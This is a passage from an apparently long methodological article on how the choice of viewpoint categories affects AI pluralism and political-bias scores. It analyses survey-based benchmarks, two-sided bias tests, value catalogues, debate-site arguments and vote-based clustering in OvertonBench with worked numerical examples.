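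Researchers sometimes divide entropy by its maximum, $\log_2 K$, to put questions with different numbers of options on one scale. The maximum score is then 1 for every list of categories, but the score still depends on the list. The model in the gun-law example has a normalized entropy of 1/1 = 1.0 on two categories and 1/2 = 0.5 on four. Merging categories never raises raw entropy, but it can raise or lower normalized entropy. Merging the two smaller categories of a 50/25/25 split raises it from 0.95 to 1.0, while merging three of four equal categories lowers it from 1.0 to 0.81. Adding an option that nobody chooses to a 50/50 split lowers normalized entropy from 1.0 to 0.63. Measures that account for how similar the categories are avoid some of these problems, and a later section covers them.

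### Survey options as categories

Most distribution scores take their categories from opinion surveys. Two datasets from 2023 established this practice. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and breaks down the answers for 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

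The answer options in a survey are a partition that pollsters made, though they look like natural categories because they come with the data. Santurkar and colleagues explain that Pew often runs a pilot with open-ended questions first, then uses the replies to decide which options to offer. A scorer who uses the survey therefore inherits the pollsters' grouping of free-text opinions.

Two OpinionQA questions on abortion show how much the groupings can differ. One asks for people's own view and has two substantive options, that abortion should be allowed in some situations or in none. The other asks what the law will be in 2050 and has four: legal with no restrictions, legal with some restrictions, illegal except in certain cases, and illegal with no exceptions. If a pollster used those four options to ask for people's own views, the first three would fall under "some situations". Suppose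 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of people chose the four options, in that order, and a model always answered "legal with no restrictions". The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers would be 0.7 with the four options and 0.1 with the two.

Pollsters keep lists of answer options short for good reasons, such as making questions clear and quick to answer. But they design the options to measure people's opinions, not to test whether a model has captured the differences between those opinions. Scoring one question at a time also can't show whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the way people's answers are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately.

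The format of the options can also change a model's answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three small models as multiple choice, as agreement scales with between 2 and 10 points, and with no options at all. In one item, a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy fears failing because math is too hard. When asked who is bad at math, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from three options. On a five-point scale it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at math, and with no options it answered "The boy." Across the study, changing the format sometimes reversed rankings. If a scorer changes the options and asks again, the score may therefore change both because the categories are different and because the model behaves differently. The merging rule covers only the effect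 of different categories, where the scorer regroups existing answers.

### When the options have an order

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA measure distance differently. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. Durmus and colleagues subtract the Jensen-Shannon distance from 1, though they note that their method would work with other measures. If everyone picks "strongly agree" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "agree" would score 0.67 by the first method and 0 by the second.

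The better method depends on whether the options have an order. Santurkar and colleagues describe survey options as typically ordered, but Merzlyakova and colleagues found that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are. The rest are weakly ordered or unordered. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, classified 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA's questions as ordered, using keywords such as "somewhat" and "often". The two counts use different criteria, but they suggest that each dataset's original measure poorly fits more than half of its questions.

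Both measures are still in use. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) still use OpinionQA's score, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses Wasserstein distance because JSD treats every mismatch alike. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, mainly uses JSD and Hellinger distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) use Wasserstein distance where the categories have an order and Jensen-Shannon distance where they don't, which seems most sensible.

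Wasserstein distance doesn't follow the merging rule once it is divided by the length of the scale. One example is a question that Wu and colleagues use as a case study, which asked Pakistanis whether protecting the environment should come first even if it slows growth and loses jobs. About 30% completely agreed, 30% mostly agreed, 23% mostly disagreed and 16% completely disagreed. Wu and colleagues compare two existing ways of predicting these shares with a language model. Direct prompting, which tells the model only the country, predicted 26%, 52%, 12% and 10%. Modular Pluralism, which averages the answers of several models trained on texts from different communities, predicted 24%, 50%, 9% and 17%. The table shows the distances between the predicted and actual shares, both on the original options and after merging them into "agree" and "disagree".

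| Measure | Direct, four options | Modular, four options | Direct, two options | Modular, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Wasserstein, divided by length | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.174 | 0.134 |

(The Jensen-Shannon distances on four options are the published ones, which use natural logarithms and so come out smaller than they would in bits. The other figures follow from the rounded shares.)

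Merging can't raise either of the first two measures. Here it lowers both, but by different amounts for the two methods. By Jensen-Shannon distance, direct prompting is slightly closer with four options, and Modular Pluralism is clearly closer with two. Merging can therefore change which method looks better.

The Wasserstein distance roughly doubles in both cases. With four options, it averages the gaps at three boundaries, but with two options, only the boundary between agreeing and disagreeing remains, and the gap was largest there. Merging two neighboring options removes one boundary from the average, so the distance rises whenever the gap at that boundary was smaller than average. In the extreme case where everyone answers "mostly agree" and the model always answers "mostly disagree", the distance is 1/3 with four options and 1 with two.

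Wu and colleagues found that different measures rarely ranked methods differently across the whole dataset. With the model Mistral-7B, direct prompting beat Modular Pluralism on Jensen-Shannon distance (0.322 against 0.329) but lost on Wasserstein distance (0.254 against 0.249). On a subset of health and environment questions, the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues' own method beat both under every measure, so the choice of measure seems to affect close comparisons but generally not large gaps.

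Numbering the options 1, 2, 3 and 4 also assumes that all steps are equally large. In the education question, moving from "a top priority" to "important, but not a top priority" counts as much as moving from "a lower priority" to "should not be done", though the second move arguably crosses from weak support to opposition. Suppose one model moves 10% of answers across the first of these steps and another moves 8% across the second. With equal steps, the second model is closer to the population, at a distance of 0.027 against 0.033. If the last step counts double, the first model is closer, at 0.025 against 0.040. The survey doesn't measure the true spacing, so a careful scorer would check whether a ranking holds under several spacings.

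### Middle and "don't know" options

When the last option is a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average position of the others. With "very good" at 1 and "very bad" at 2, "neither" sits at 1.5. If people split evenly between those two answers, a model that always answers "neither" and a model that always answers "very good" tie, because each has a Wasserstein distance of half the scale from people's answers. The total variation distance is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Without the middle option, the first model would have had to pick a side, and its score would depend on how it chose.

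Survey researchers have long known that small changes in answer format can substantially shift the attitudes people report, as Merzlyakova and colleagues note. A middle option could therefore change the distributions for both people and models. It can also be unclear whether people and models had the same options. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The list shown to the model has a fourth option, "Depends on the situation", which the question doesn't mention and interviewers may have recorded only when people volunteered it. The model assigned 67.3% of the probability to that option and 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", the answer about 31% of Americans gave. Dropping the fourth option and rescaling the rest would raise the model's 0.8% only to 2.4%, so the mismatch would remain in this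 case.

Dropping an option is different from merging it with another, and can raise or lower any of these distances. Suppose 45% of people agree, 45% disagree and 10% don't know, while a model's answers are 20% agree, 20% disagree and 60% "don't know". The total variation distance is 0.5, but dropping "don't know" leaves both split 50/50 and lowers the distance to 0. If instead "don't know" makes up 90% of both people's and the model's answers, and the rest are 5% agree and 5% disagree for people but 10% agree for the model, dropping it raises the distance from 0.05 to 0.5.

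OpinionQA leaves refusals out of its main score and reports them separately. Refusal rates can differ greatly between people and models. The survey respondents refused 1.5% of the time, while AI21's j1-grande put 21.2% of its probability on refusing and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put 2.0%. GlobalOpinionQA often lists "Don't know" as an ordinary option, so it counts as another viewpoint. Wu and colleagues remove such options for Wasserstein distance, because "don't know" has no place on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Their Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't require a scale and can include them, so the two measures may be scoring the same answers on different lists of options.

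## Lists written in advance, from two sides to long catalogues

The easiest way to get a viewpoint list is to write it before collecting any opinions. Researchers and AI companies sometimes write these lists themselves and sometimes take them from a language model or the users of a debate site. Anyone can inspect such a list, but its entries may not match the groups that appear when people vote on statements or write freely. The lists range from two entries to more than a dozen.

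### Two sides

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* uses nearly the shortest list possible. Lake and colleagues took 434 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and drew five answers to each from several versions of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 then labeled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat version mostly presented both sides.

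If "yes" and "no" are the only viewpoints on the list, an answer labeled "both" has full coverage. It gets that label whether it offers one argument per side or ten, and whether or not the evidence favors one side. On the Noah's Ark question, a score that rewarded "both" would reward false balance. Lake and colleagues note that the right answer may be "it depends", but their labels don't include that option. An answer that rejects a question's premise could end up under "other" with off-topic answers. These limits matter little for their study, which describes how training changes answers and doesn't rank systems, but they would matter for a pluralism score that used the same labels.

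To test their models for political bias, AI companies compare how they treat two opposing sides. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the two responses and counts them as even-handed if they are similarly helpful and detailed and offer similarly strong evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The grader also records whether a response acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the tested model refuses the request.

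Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These scores were largely separate from how often a model acknowledged the other side. Grok 4 did so in 34% of its responses and Llama 4 in 31%, even though their even-handedness scores were 30 points apart. A model can get full marks by writing an equally one-sided essay for each side, so the score measures symmetry between two responses and is a weak measure of how many viewpoints either contains.

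The latest models may score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

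Two-sided tests from different companies can also produce quite different results for the same model. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models. Both figures could be right, because each company chose its own prompts and its own definition of a refusal.

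The main advantage of using two sides is that each prompt serves as a control for the other. If a model is brief with everyone, the pair still passes. Nobody has to decide how many viewpoints exist, and a critic can check any pair to see whether one prompt is worded more sympathetically. Graders also agree fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

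Splitting and merging can still change the score, because someone has to divide politics into topics. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight, though it suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. Topics have nine pairs on average, so a model that failed every pair on one topic would lose about 0.7 percentage points. If the designers had split that topic into three, with nine pairs each, a model that failed all three would lose about 2 points.

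Testing only two sides leaves out all other positions and treats each side as uniform. A pair of prompts about the two parties' healthcare policies doesn't show how a model treats someone who wants the government to run all hospitals, someone who wants it out of healthcare altogether, or disagreements within a party. A test with two sides would have to merge or drop most of OvertonBench's six viewpoints on gun control.

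Broadcasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 2007 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, a report on impartiality. It argued that British broadcasters had mostly thought of impartiality as balancing two sides, like a seesaw, in party politics and industrial disputes. Party politics had since become less central, and the country had a wider range of cultures, beliefs and identities, so many arguments had more than two sides. The report replaced the seesaw with the "wagon wheel" from televised cricket, a diagram with lines of different lengths running in many directions to show where a batsman has hit the ball.

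The BBC report also treated the number of sides and the space each deserves as separate questions. On climate change, it said the weight of evidence no longer justified giving opponents of the scientific consensus equal space. A coverage score that counts every viewpoint equally can't give a weaker position less weight unless the scorer drops it from the list.

### Degrees of support and kinds of reason

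One way to add detail is to record how strongly a text leans to one side. OpenAI did this in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with questions on about 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. Across the five versions, the models stayed close to neutral when the wording was neutral or mildly slanted and showed more bias when it was charged, especially in a liberal direction. A test with only one liberal and one conservative version could have missed this, depending on how strongly its designers worded them.

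A scale still puts every position on a single line. Tim Draws and colleagues added a second dimension in *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions With Debated Topics* (2022). They had crowd workers label tweets with a stance, on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and with what they call a logic of evaluation, the kind of reason the tweet relies on, such as moral grounds or economic effects. The workers' labels were acceptably reliable, and Draws and colleagues concluded that the two dimensions allowed more meaningful analysis than "for" and "against".

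They then applied both dimensions to search engines in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results* (2023). Their measure compares a ranked list of results with an ideal mix of stances and reasons that the researchers define beforehand. They found considerable bias across queries, topics and search engines, and showed that existing methods for reordering results could greatly reduce it.

Suppose that four search results mildly support school uniforms and four strongly oppose them. If we only count the results on each side, they are perfectly balanced. On a stance scale from −3 to 3, with mild support counted as 1 and strong opposition as −3, the average is −1, so the page leans against uniforms. The second dimension can reveal a different imbalance, for example if all the supporting results are about cost and all the opposing ones are about freedom.

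This extra detail makes full coverage much harder. Draws and colleagues use seven kinds of reason, so seven stances give up to 49 combinations, and a page with ten results can cover only about a fifth of them. Many combinations may also have hardly any supporters. The scorer therefore has to decide which ones a good page should include, and that choice can affect the score as much as the labels do.

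### Catalogues of values

A list can also name the values at stake instead of the positions people take. The best-known catalogue comes from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), a project led by Taylor Sorensen that used GPT-4 to write values, rights and duties for about 31,000 situations people had described. The catalogue has about 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation, and human reviewers judged 91% of them high quality.

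A value differs from a position because people on opposite sides may appeal to the same value. Supporters of gun control may argue from safety, and so may people who want a gun to protect their home. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, a value can support an action, oppose it or do either, depending on the circumstances. Its lists therefore group viewpoints differently from a split into for and against, and neither grouping is a finer version of the other.

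*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) scores responses against these lists. It uses an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, to measure coverage, the percentage of listed values that a response reflects. In the paper's own system, six small language models comment on a situation and a larger model summarizes their comments. Coverage was 27.8% higher than with the best alternative method when the larger model was Llama 2 13B, and 50.3% higher when it was ChatGPT. Human raters and GPT-4 also found the system's responses more pluralistic.

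Telling a model to reflect diverse values didn't reliably raise coverage. The model often fell back on a template ("On one hand", then "on the other", then a conclusion), which has room for two sides but perhaps not for seven values. The system in *Modular Pluralism* does better, but it also depends on a short list. Feng and colleagues trained the six small models on news and social media from the left, the center and the right, so they produced responses from a political list and scored them against a moral one.

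*VITAL* (2025), a benchmark by Anudeex Shetty and colleagues, applies the same kind of check to health, using about 13,100 situations in which people's values may conflict. It tests eight language models and shows that existing methods for making models more pluralistic fall short on health questions. A method that works on a general catalogue therefore may not work on a specialized one.

Checking which values a response mentions rewards it for bringing up many considerations, but may not show whether it explains which side each one supports. For example, a response that says only that property rights matter in a dispute might get credit for that value without saying whose rights they are or what follows from them.

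Feng and colleagues separately tested whether models could judge if a value supported or opposed an action in a given situation. With ChatGPT, their system was right 85.5% of the time, and a prompt that requested diverse values was right 85.1% of the time. When they added cases in which the value could either support or oppose the action, accuracy fell to 73.0% for their system and 65.9% for the prompt. Some drop is unsurprising, because the models now had three options instead of two. But the gap between the methods also grew from 0.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so the two-option test had greatly understated the difference between them.

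Near-duplicate values are a bigger problem for the coverage score. The redundant lists that Fu and colleagues cleaned before training their models came from this catalogue. They attribute the redundancy partly to overlap between the categories of values, rights and duties. In one of their examples, several entries use legal or moral language to express the same idea, that an action violates someone's property rights.

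Suppose three of a list's seven entries are versions of property rights. Response A discusses only property rights, and response B discusses two of the other four values. If the entailment model judges each entry separately, A gets credit for all three versions and scores 3/7, while B scores 2/7. If the scorer merges the three versions, the list has five entries, and A scores 1/5 while B scores 2/5. Keeping the duplicates therefore gives the higher score to the response that raises fewer considerations.

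Removing the duplicates took two steps. Fu and colleagues first used software to flag pairs of entries whose similarity was above 0.65 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A language model then judged each flagged pair three times, and they deleted one of the two entries if it called them redundant at least twice. They tried five language models for this job on 100 pairs that people had labeled. The models agreed with the human labels between 64.1% and 93.0% of the time, so a different judge could have left noticeably different lists. (They chose Qwen3-14B, which agreed 90.5% of the time and was cheaper to run than the best one.)

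After this cleaning, 3,531 situations had fewer than five entries. The team dropped the 247 that had only one or two. For the other 3,284, a language model wrote new perspectives until each list had five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them. This makes the lists more uniform, but some situations may involve only three or four distinct considerations. If a response covers the three original entries but neither of the two additions, its score falls from 1 to 0.6. The researchers set the minimum of five because they wanted diverse training data, so it isn't evidence that people see at least five values in every situation.

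### Arguments from a debate site

On Kialo, the moderated debate site behind *PERSPECTRA*, users post arguments for and against a claim. The benchmark has 762 of these arguments on 100 topics, 373 for and 389 against. Each topic has between 4 and 18 arguments, with an average of 7.6. Nie and colleagues say that using Kialo's own divisions makes their benchmark less subjective, because they didn't draw the boundaries themselves. This protects against researchers adjusting a list to suit their results, but the boundaries still depend on what Kialo's users chose to post and how moderators organized it.

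These lists are finer than a list with only "for" and "against", but they share its main weakness. Each argument belongs to one side, so someone who thinks the answer depends on the circumstances still has to argue for one or the other. The two sides also need not have the same number of arguments. One topic has 11 arguments in favor, and no topic has more than 18 in total. If a scorer measured coverage with that topic's list, a response that gave every argument in favor and none against would score at least 11/18, or 0.61.

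Nie and colleagues mainly use the arguments to test how well language models tell viewpoints apart. GPT-4o rewrote each argument as five Reddit-style comments of about 100 words each. For the counting task, the researchers joined several of these comments into one text and asked a model to count the distinct opinions in it. The correct answer was the number of Kialo arguments the comments came from.

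The best of the 12 models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, gave the right number of opinions for 36.2% of 500 texts. GPT-4o scored 29.2%, and people scored 44.0%. But people were off by 1.01 opinions on average, compared with 0.97 for QwQ-32B and 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

All 12 models failed on the same 47 texts, giving 564 wrong answers. Of these, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low and the rest were invalid. The percentages describe only the hardest texts, but Nie and colleagues report the same tendency to answer too high for the task in general. They think models mistake differences in wording for differences in opinion.

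Some of the apparent overcounting may come from the answer key. In one example, eight passages about schools and mental health come from four Kialo arguments, and four of the passages say that schools harm students by pressing them to conform. One of those four also describes a girl whose family moved her to online school because of bullying, which is the main point of another passage. GPT-4o had Reddit material available when it rewrote the arguments, so a passage can contain more than the argument behind it. People also missed the official number more than half the time. Models probably do split too much, but the number of opinions in a text seems uncertain by about one even for careful readers.

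Nie and colleagues also tested whether models could match a rewritten passage to the right argument on the topic's full list, which is close to what a scorer does when checking coverage. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose the right argument 83.6% of the time and an argument on the right side 92.4% of the time, so in more than half of its errors it picked the wrong argument on the right side. One passage on trophy hunting, for example, combined the points that hunting pays for conservation and that it helps local communities. The correct match was the conservation argument, but the list also had a separate entry on local communities. If the list had only two sides, confusing these two arguments would not affect the score.

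Sorting texts into two sides causes errors too. In another task, models judged whether most of the passages in a text were for or against a claim. GPT-4o was right 76.4% of the time and people 85.6%. All the models failed on 34 of the texts. In 20 of those, a passage granted a point to one side before arguing for the other, such as conceding that cannabis carries health risks before calling for legalization. People with mixed views often write this way, so a two-sided list is probably least reliable for them, and it already leaves out their position.

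## Grouping people by how they vote on each other's statements

A list of two opposing viewpoints leaves out people who want stricter gun laws but also value the right to own a gun. Researchers can instead have people vote on each other's statements and treat those who vote alike as sharing a viewpoint. OvertonBench, the benchmark behind the gun-control example, works this way, so nobody has to name the viewpoints in advance. But researchers still have to decide how similar two people's votes must be to count as one viewpoint, and that decision can affect the score more than the AI system's answer does.

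### How the study worked

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited about 1,200 people (1,208 in the conference proceedings, 1,209 in the body of the paper) through the paid survey site Prolific, matching the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents.

Fifteen of the questions are political and come from Model Slant, a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of how politically slanted people find AI answers. Poole-Dayan's team started with 30 of the study's questions, ran a pilot with 100 people, and dropped those where nearly everyone agreed, most people were neutral, or few people cared. The other 45 questions, such as whether piracy is theft and whether soulmates are real, come from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people from many countries.

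For each question, participants first wrote a short answer. They then read answers from eight AI systems and rated each one from 1 to 5 for how well it represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least 10 statements by other people. The researchers use the votes to group participants and the ratings to determine which groups an AI answer covers. Leaving the ratings out of the grouping is a strength of the design, because the list of viewpoints doesn't depend on which AI systems the researchers test.

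The first participants had no earlier answers to vote on. On the political questions, the team gave them 10 statements from the pilot. The PRISM questions had no pilot data, so an OpenAI model wrote eight statements in the style of pilot participants.

Average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.43 for DeepSeek V3. After adjusting for differences between questions, the top score is 0.417, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarize the range as 0.35–0.41. Only Gemma's adjusted score differed significantly from the average. If a group counts as covered when at least one of the eight systems satisfied it, the score is 0.69, so about three in ten groups found none of the eight answers good enough.

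### From votes to groups

The clustering starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An entry is 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree", 0 for "neutral", or blank if the participant didn't vote on that statement. Here is a small invented example.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | | 0 | −1 |
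| Cara | −1 | −1 | 1 | |

The software compares two people only on the statements they both voted on. Ana and Ben both voted on statements 1 and 4 and agreed each time, so the distance between them is 0. Ana and Cara both voted on statements 1 and 2 and disagreed each time, so their ordinary (Euclidean) distance is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or about 2.8. If the software filled the blanks with zeros instead, it would treat everyone who skipped a statement as neutral about it, and the distance between Ana and Ben would no longer be 0.

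The real tables probably have many blanks. Each question has roughly 70 statements, about 60 from participants and the rest from the team, and participants had to vote on only 10. Two people who each voted on 10 of the 70 at random would have between one and two statements in common on average. The actual overlap is probably larger, since some people voted on more than 10 and early participants chose from a small pool. Still, many comparisons between people may rest on a few votes.

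People with few votes also tend to end up near the middle of the map of opinions, simply because less is known about them. To correct for this, the software applies a scaling factor to each participant $i$:

$$\text{scaling}(i)=\sqrt{\frac{d}{d_i}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of statements and $d_i$ is the number that participant $i$ voted on. Someone who voted on 10 of 70 statements gets a factor of 2.6, and someone who voted on 40 gets 1.3. If the correction moves people with few votes too far out, some of them will look like outliers because of their short voting records rather than their views.

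The next step is a variant of k-means, a standard clustering method. In ordinary k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$. The software places $k$ centers among the participants, assigns each participant to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted a version from Polis, an online deliberation tool that groups participants by their votes. This version doesn't need a fixed $k$. The software finds the participant who is furthest from any center and starts a new group if that distance exceeds a threshold. It also merges very similar groups and stops when there is nothing left to split or merge.

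### Choosing among 270 groupings

This procedure has four settings: the maximum number of groups (10 or 20), the distance threshold for starting a new group (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), the outlier threshold (0.2, 0.6 or 1.0) and the minimum group size (1, 3 or 5). The team tried all 54 combinations for every question. Because the result also depends on random starting positions, they ran each combination five times and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette score among the 270 runs for that question.

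The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one. For participant $i$ it is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance to the other members of the participant's own group and $b_i$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If these distances are 1 and 2, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the participant clearly belongs in the group, 0 means that they are on the border, and a negative score means that another group would be a better fit. The score of a whole grouping is the average over participants.

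The mean silhouette score across questions was 0.38. For a participant with that score, the average distance to members of their own group is 62% of the average distance to members of the nearest other group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call this moderate separation, with some overlap between adjacent groups. The score is somewhat inflated because the team picked the best of 270 attempts, and some groupings will score well by luck.

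A bigger problem is that the best-separated grouping is not necessarily the most useful list of viewpoints. If one grouping has 15 groups and a silhouette score of 0.38, and another has 5 groups and a score of 0.37, the software picks the first, though the difference is negligible and the second would give quite different coverage scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't report how close the runners-up came. (Mathematicians have proved that no clustering method can meet every one of a few natural requirements, so a better algorithm wouldn't remove the need to choose.)

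The silhouette score may also favor groups of one. Someone alone in a group is usually given a score of 0, while a person who fits badly in a larger group may have a negative score. Moving that person into their own group would then raise the average, and it also tends to leave the remaining members closer together.

### Do the groups reflect real viewpoints?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose votes over automatic text analysis because votes let participants indicate for themselves whose views they share. They argue that this is fairer than having an external algorithm divide participants into groups. Using votes also keeps language models' biases out of the groups and removes the need for people to check a model's classifications.

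Voting reveals agreement that a comparison of wording might miss, since two people can describe the same position in very different words. But participants voted only on statements. An algorithm with four adjustable settings sorted them into groups, and nobody asked them whether they belonged with the others in their group. A language model also wrote the opening statements for 45 of the 60 questions.

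The team's main evidence for the groups is that approval was 85% within groups and 49% across them, while disapproval was 6% within groups and 38% across them. A random division of participants wouldn't produce such gaps, so the groups capture some real disagreement.

However, the software formed the groups from the same votes. It grouped people who agreed with the same statements, so members were likely to approve of each other's statements. A stricter test would hide some votes, form the groups from the rest and check whether the groups predict the hidden votes. The 85% figure also leaves out groups with only one member, because they have no internal votes to count.

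### Groups with one member

One-person groups are common on the political questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish each system's coverage and weighted coverage for all 15, and because about 60 people answered each question, readers can often work out the group sizes from these figures.

The question on gay conversion therapy has 13 groups. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.154 on it without weights (2 of 13 groups) and 0.820 with them (50 of 61 people). The other 11 groups therefore have one person each.

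All eight systems represented the large majority on this question. Their coverage scores range from 0.15 to 0.38 and mostly reflect how many of the outliers, each counted as a group of one, rated the answer 4 or 5. If the scorer left out these one-person groups, all eight would score 1. Including them therefore lowers every score by more than 0.6, while the best and worst systems differ by only 0.23.

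The same kind of arithmetic gives a minimum number of one-person groups on other questions.

| Question | Participants | Groups | One-person groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans rights | 58 | 3 | 1 |
| Diversity (DEI) programs | 60 | 4 | at least 1 |
| Russia as an ally | 59 | 8 | at least 4 |
| Death penalty | 61 | 9 | at least 4 |
| Mass deportations | 60 | 11 | at least 4 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 61 | 13 | at least 11 |
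| Firing government workers | 59 | 19 | at least 12 |

On DEI programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four groups and scored 0.25. Its weighted coverage was 0.017, so that group had only one participant. On mass deportations, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the 11 groups and scored 0.364, but GPT-4.1's four groups had 46 members in total and Llama 4 Maverick's had four. Even trans rights, the topic with the fewest groups, had groups of 47, 10 and 1.

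Across the 15 political questions, at least 42 of the 144 groups have only one member, and at least 11 of the questions have such a group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe tiny groups as rare, which isn't true of these questions. It may be true of the other 45 questions, for which they don't publish individual results.

Some of these people may well hold distinct views that deserve an entry. One person in 60 represents about 1.7% of US adults, or more than four million people. But a single participant could also look unusual because they voted on few statements, misread one or clicked carelessly. A larger sample would help tell these cases apart. If 1.7% of the population holds a view, about ten people in a sample of 600 should hold it and vote alike, while careless voters would still be scattered.

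### Why political questions scored lower

Average coverage was 0.28 on the political questions and 0.43 on the PRISM questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute the gap to the political questions having more groups.

That explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. The number of groups is only weakly linked to coverage. The gap also grows when each group counts in proportion to its size, with average weighted coverage of 0.32 on political questions and 0.53 on the others. If longer lists were the main cause, it should shrink, because weighted coverage is much less sensitive to how finely people are divided. The systems' answers evidently satisfied fewer people on political questions, however they are grouped.

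The rankings also change with the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on political questions, at 0.374, and DeepSeek V3 was near the bottom, at 0.240. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first, at 0.498, and o4-mini was second to last, at 0.400. DeepSeek V3 leads overall partly because three quarters of the questions come from PRISM, so the ranking depends on the mix of topics as well as on how people are grouped. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that no system is the most pluralistic on every kind of question.

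### What the team tested and what it didn't

When the team lowered the coverage threshold, the ranking changed less within each set of questions than on the full set. For unweighted coverage, the median rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64 on all 60 questions, 0.84 on the political questions alone and 0.93 on the PRISM questions alone. The correlation is probably lower on the full set because five of the eight systems have nearly tied overall scores, between 0.381 and 0.393, so a few groups crossing the threshold can reorder them. The team didn't try thresholds above 4, which would show how the systems compare when people demand a better match.

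The published paper gives no rankings for other cluster settings, although the team computed 270 groupings for each question to choose one. This is the most important missing test, because the settings visibly changed the lists of groups. Six of the 15 political questions have more than 10 groups, so a maximum of 10 would have shortened their lists. With a minimum group size of five, no question could have had more than about 12 groups.

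Some reasonable settings might leave the ranking almost unchanged. On gay conversion therapy, dropping the one-person groups would raise every system's score. That matters less for the ranking than for the claim that systems cover only about 40% of viewpoints, but it would also erase the differences between systems on that question. On DEI programs, dropping the one-person groups would remove the only group Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers. Without a full rerun, it's hard to say how these changes would add up over 60 questions.

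Poole-Dayan and colleagues released a dataset with the paper. Fu and colleagues, who used it, report that it includes participants' written answers and group assignments. Anyone with those assignments and the original ratings could drop or merge the smallest groups and recompute the ranking. Repeating the clustering would also require the votes. The most informative result would be the range of ranks each system gets across all 54 settings.

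### Scoring new systems on old groups

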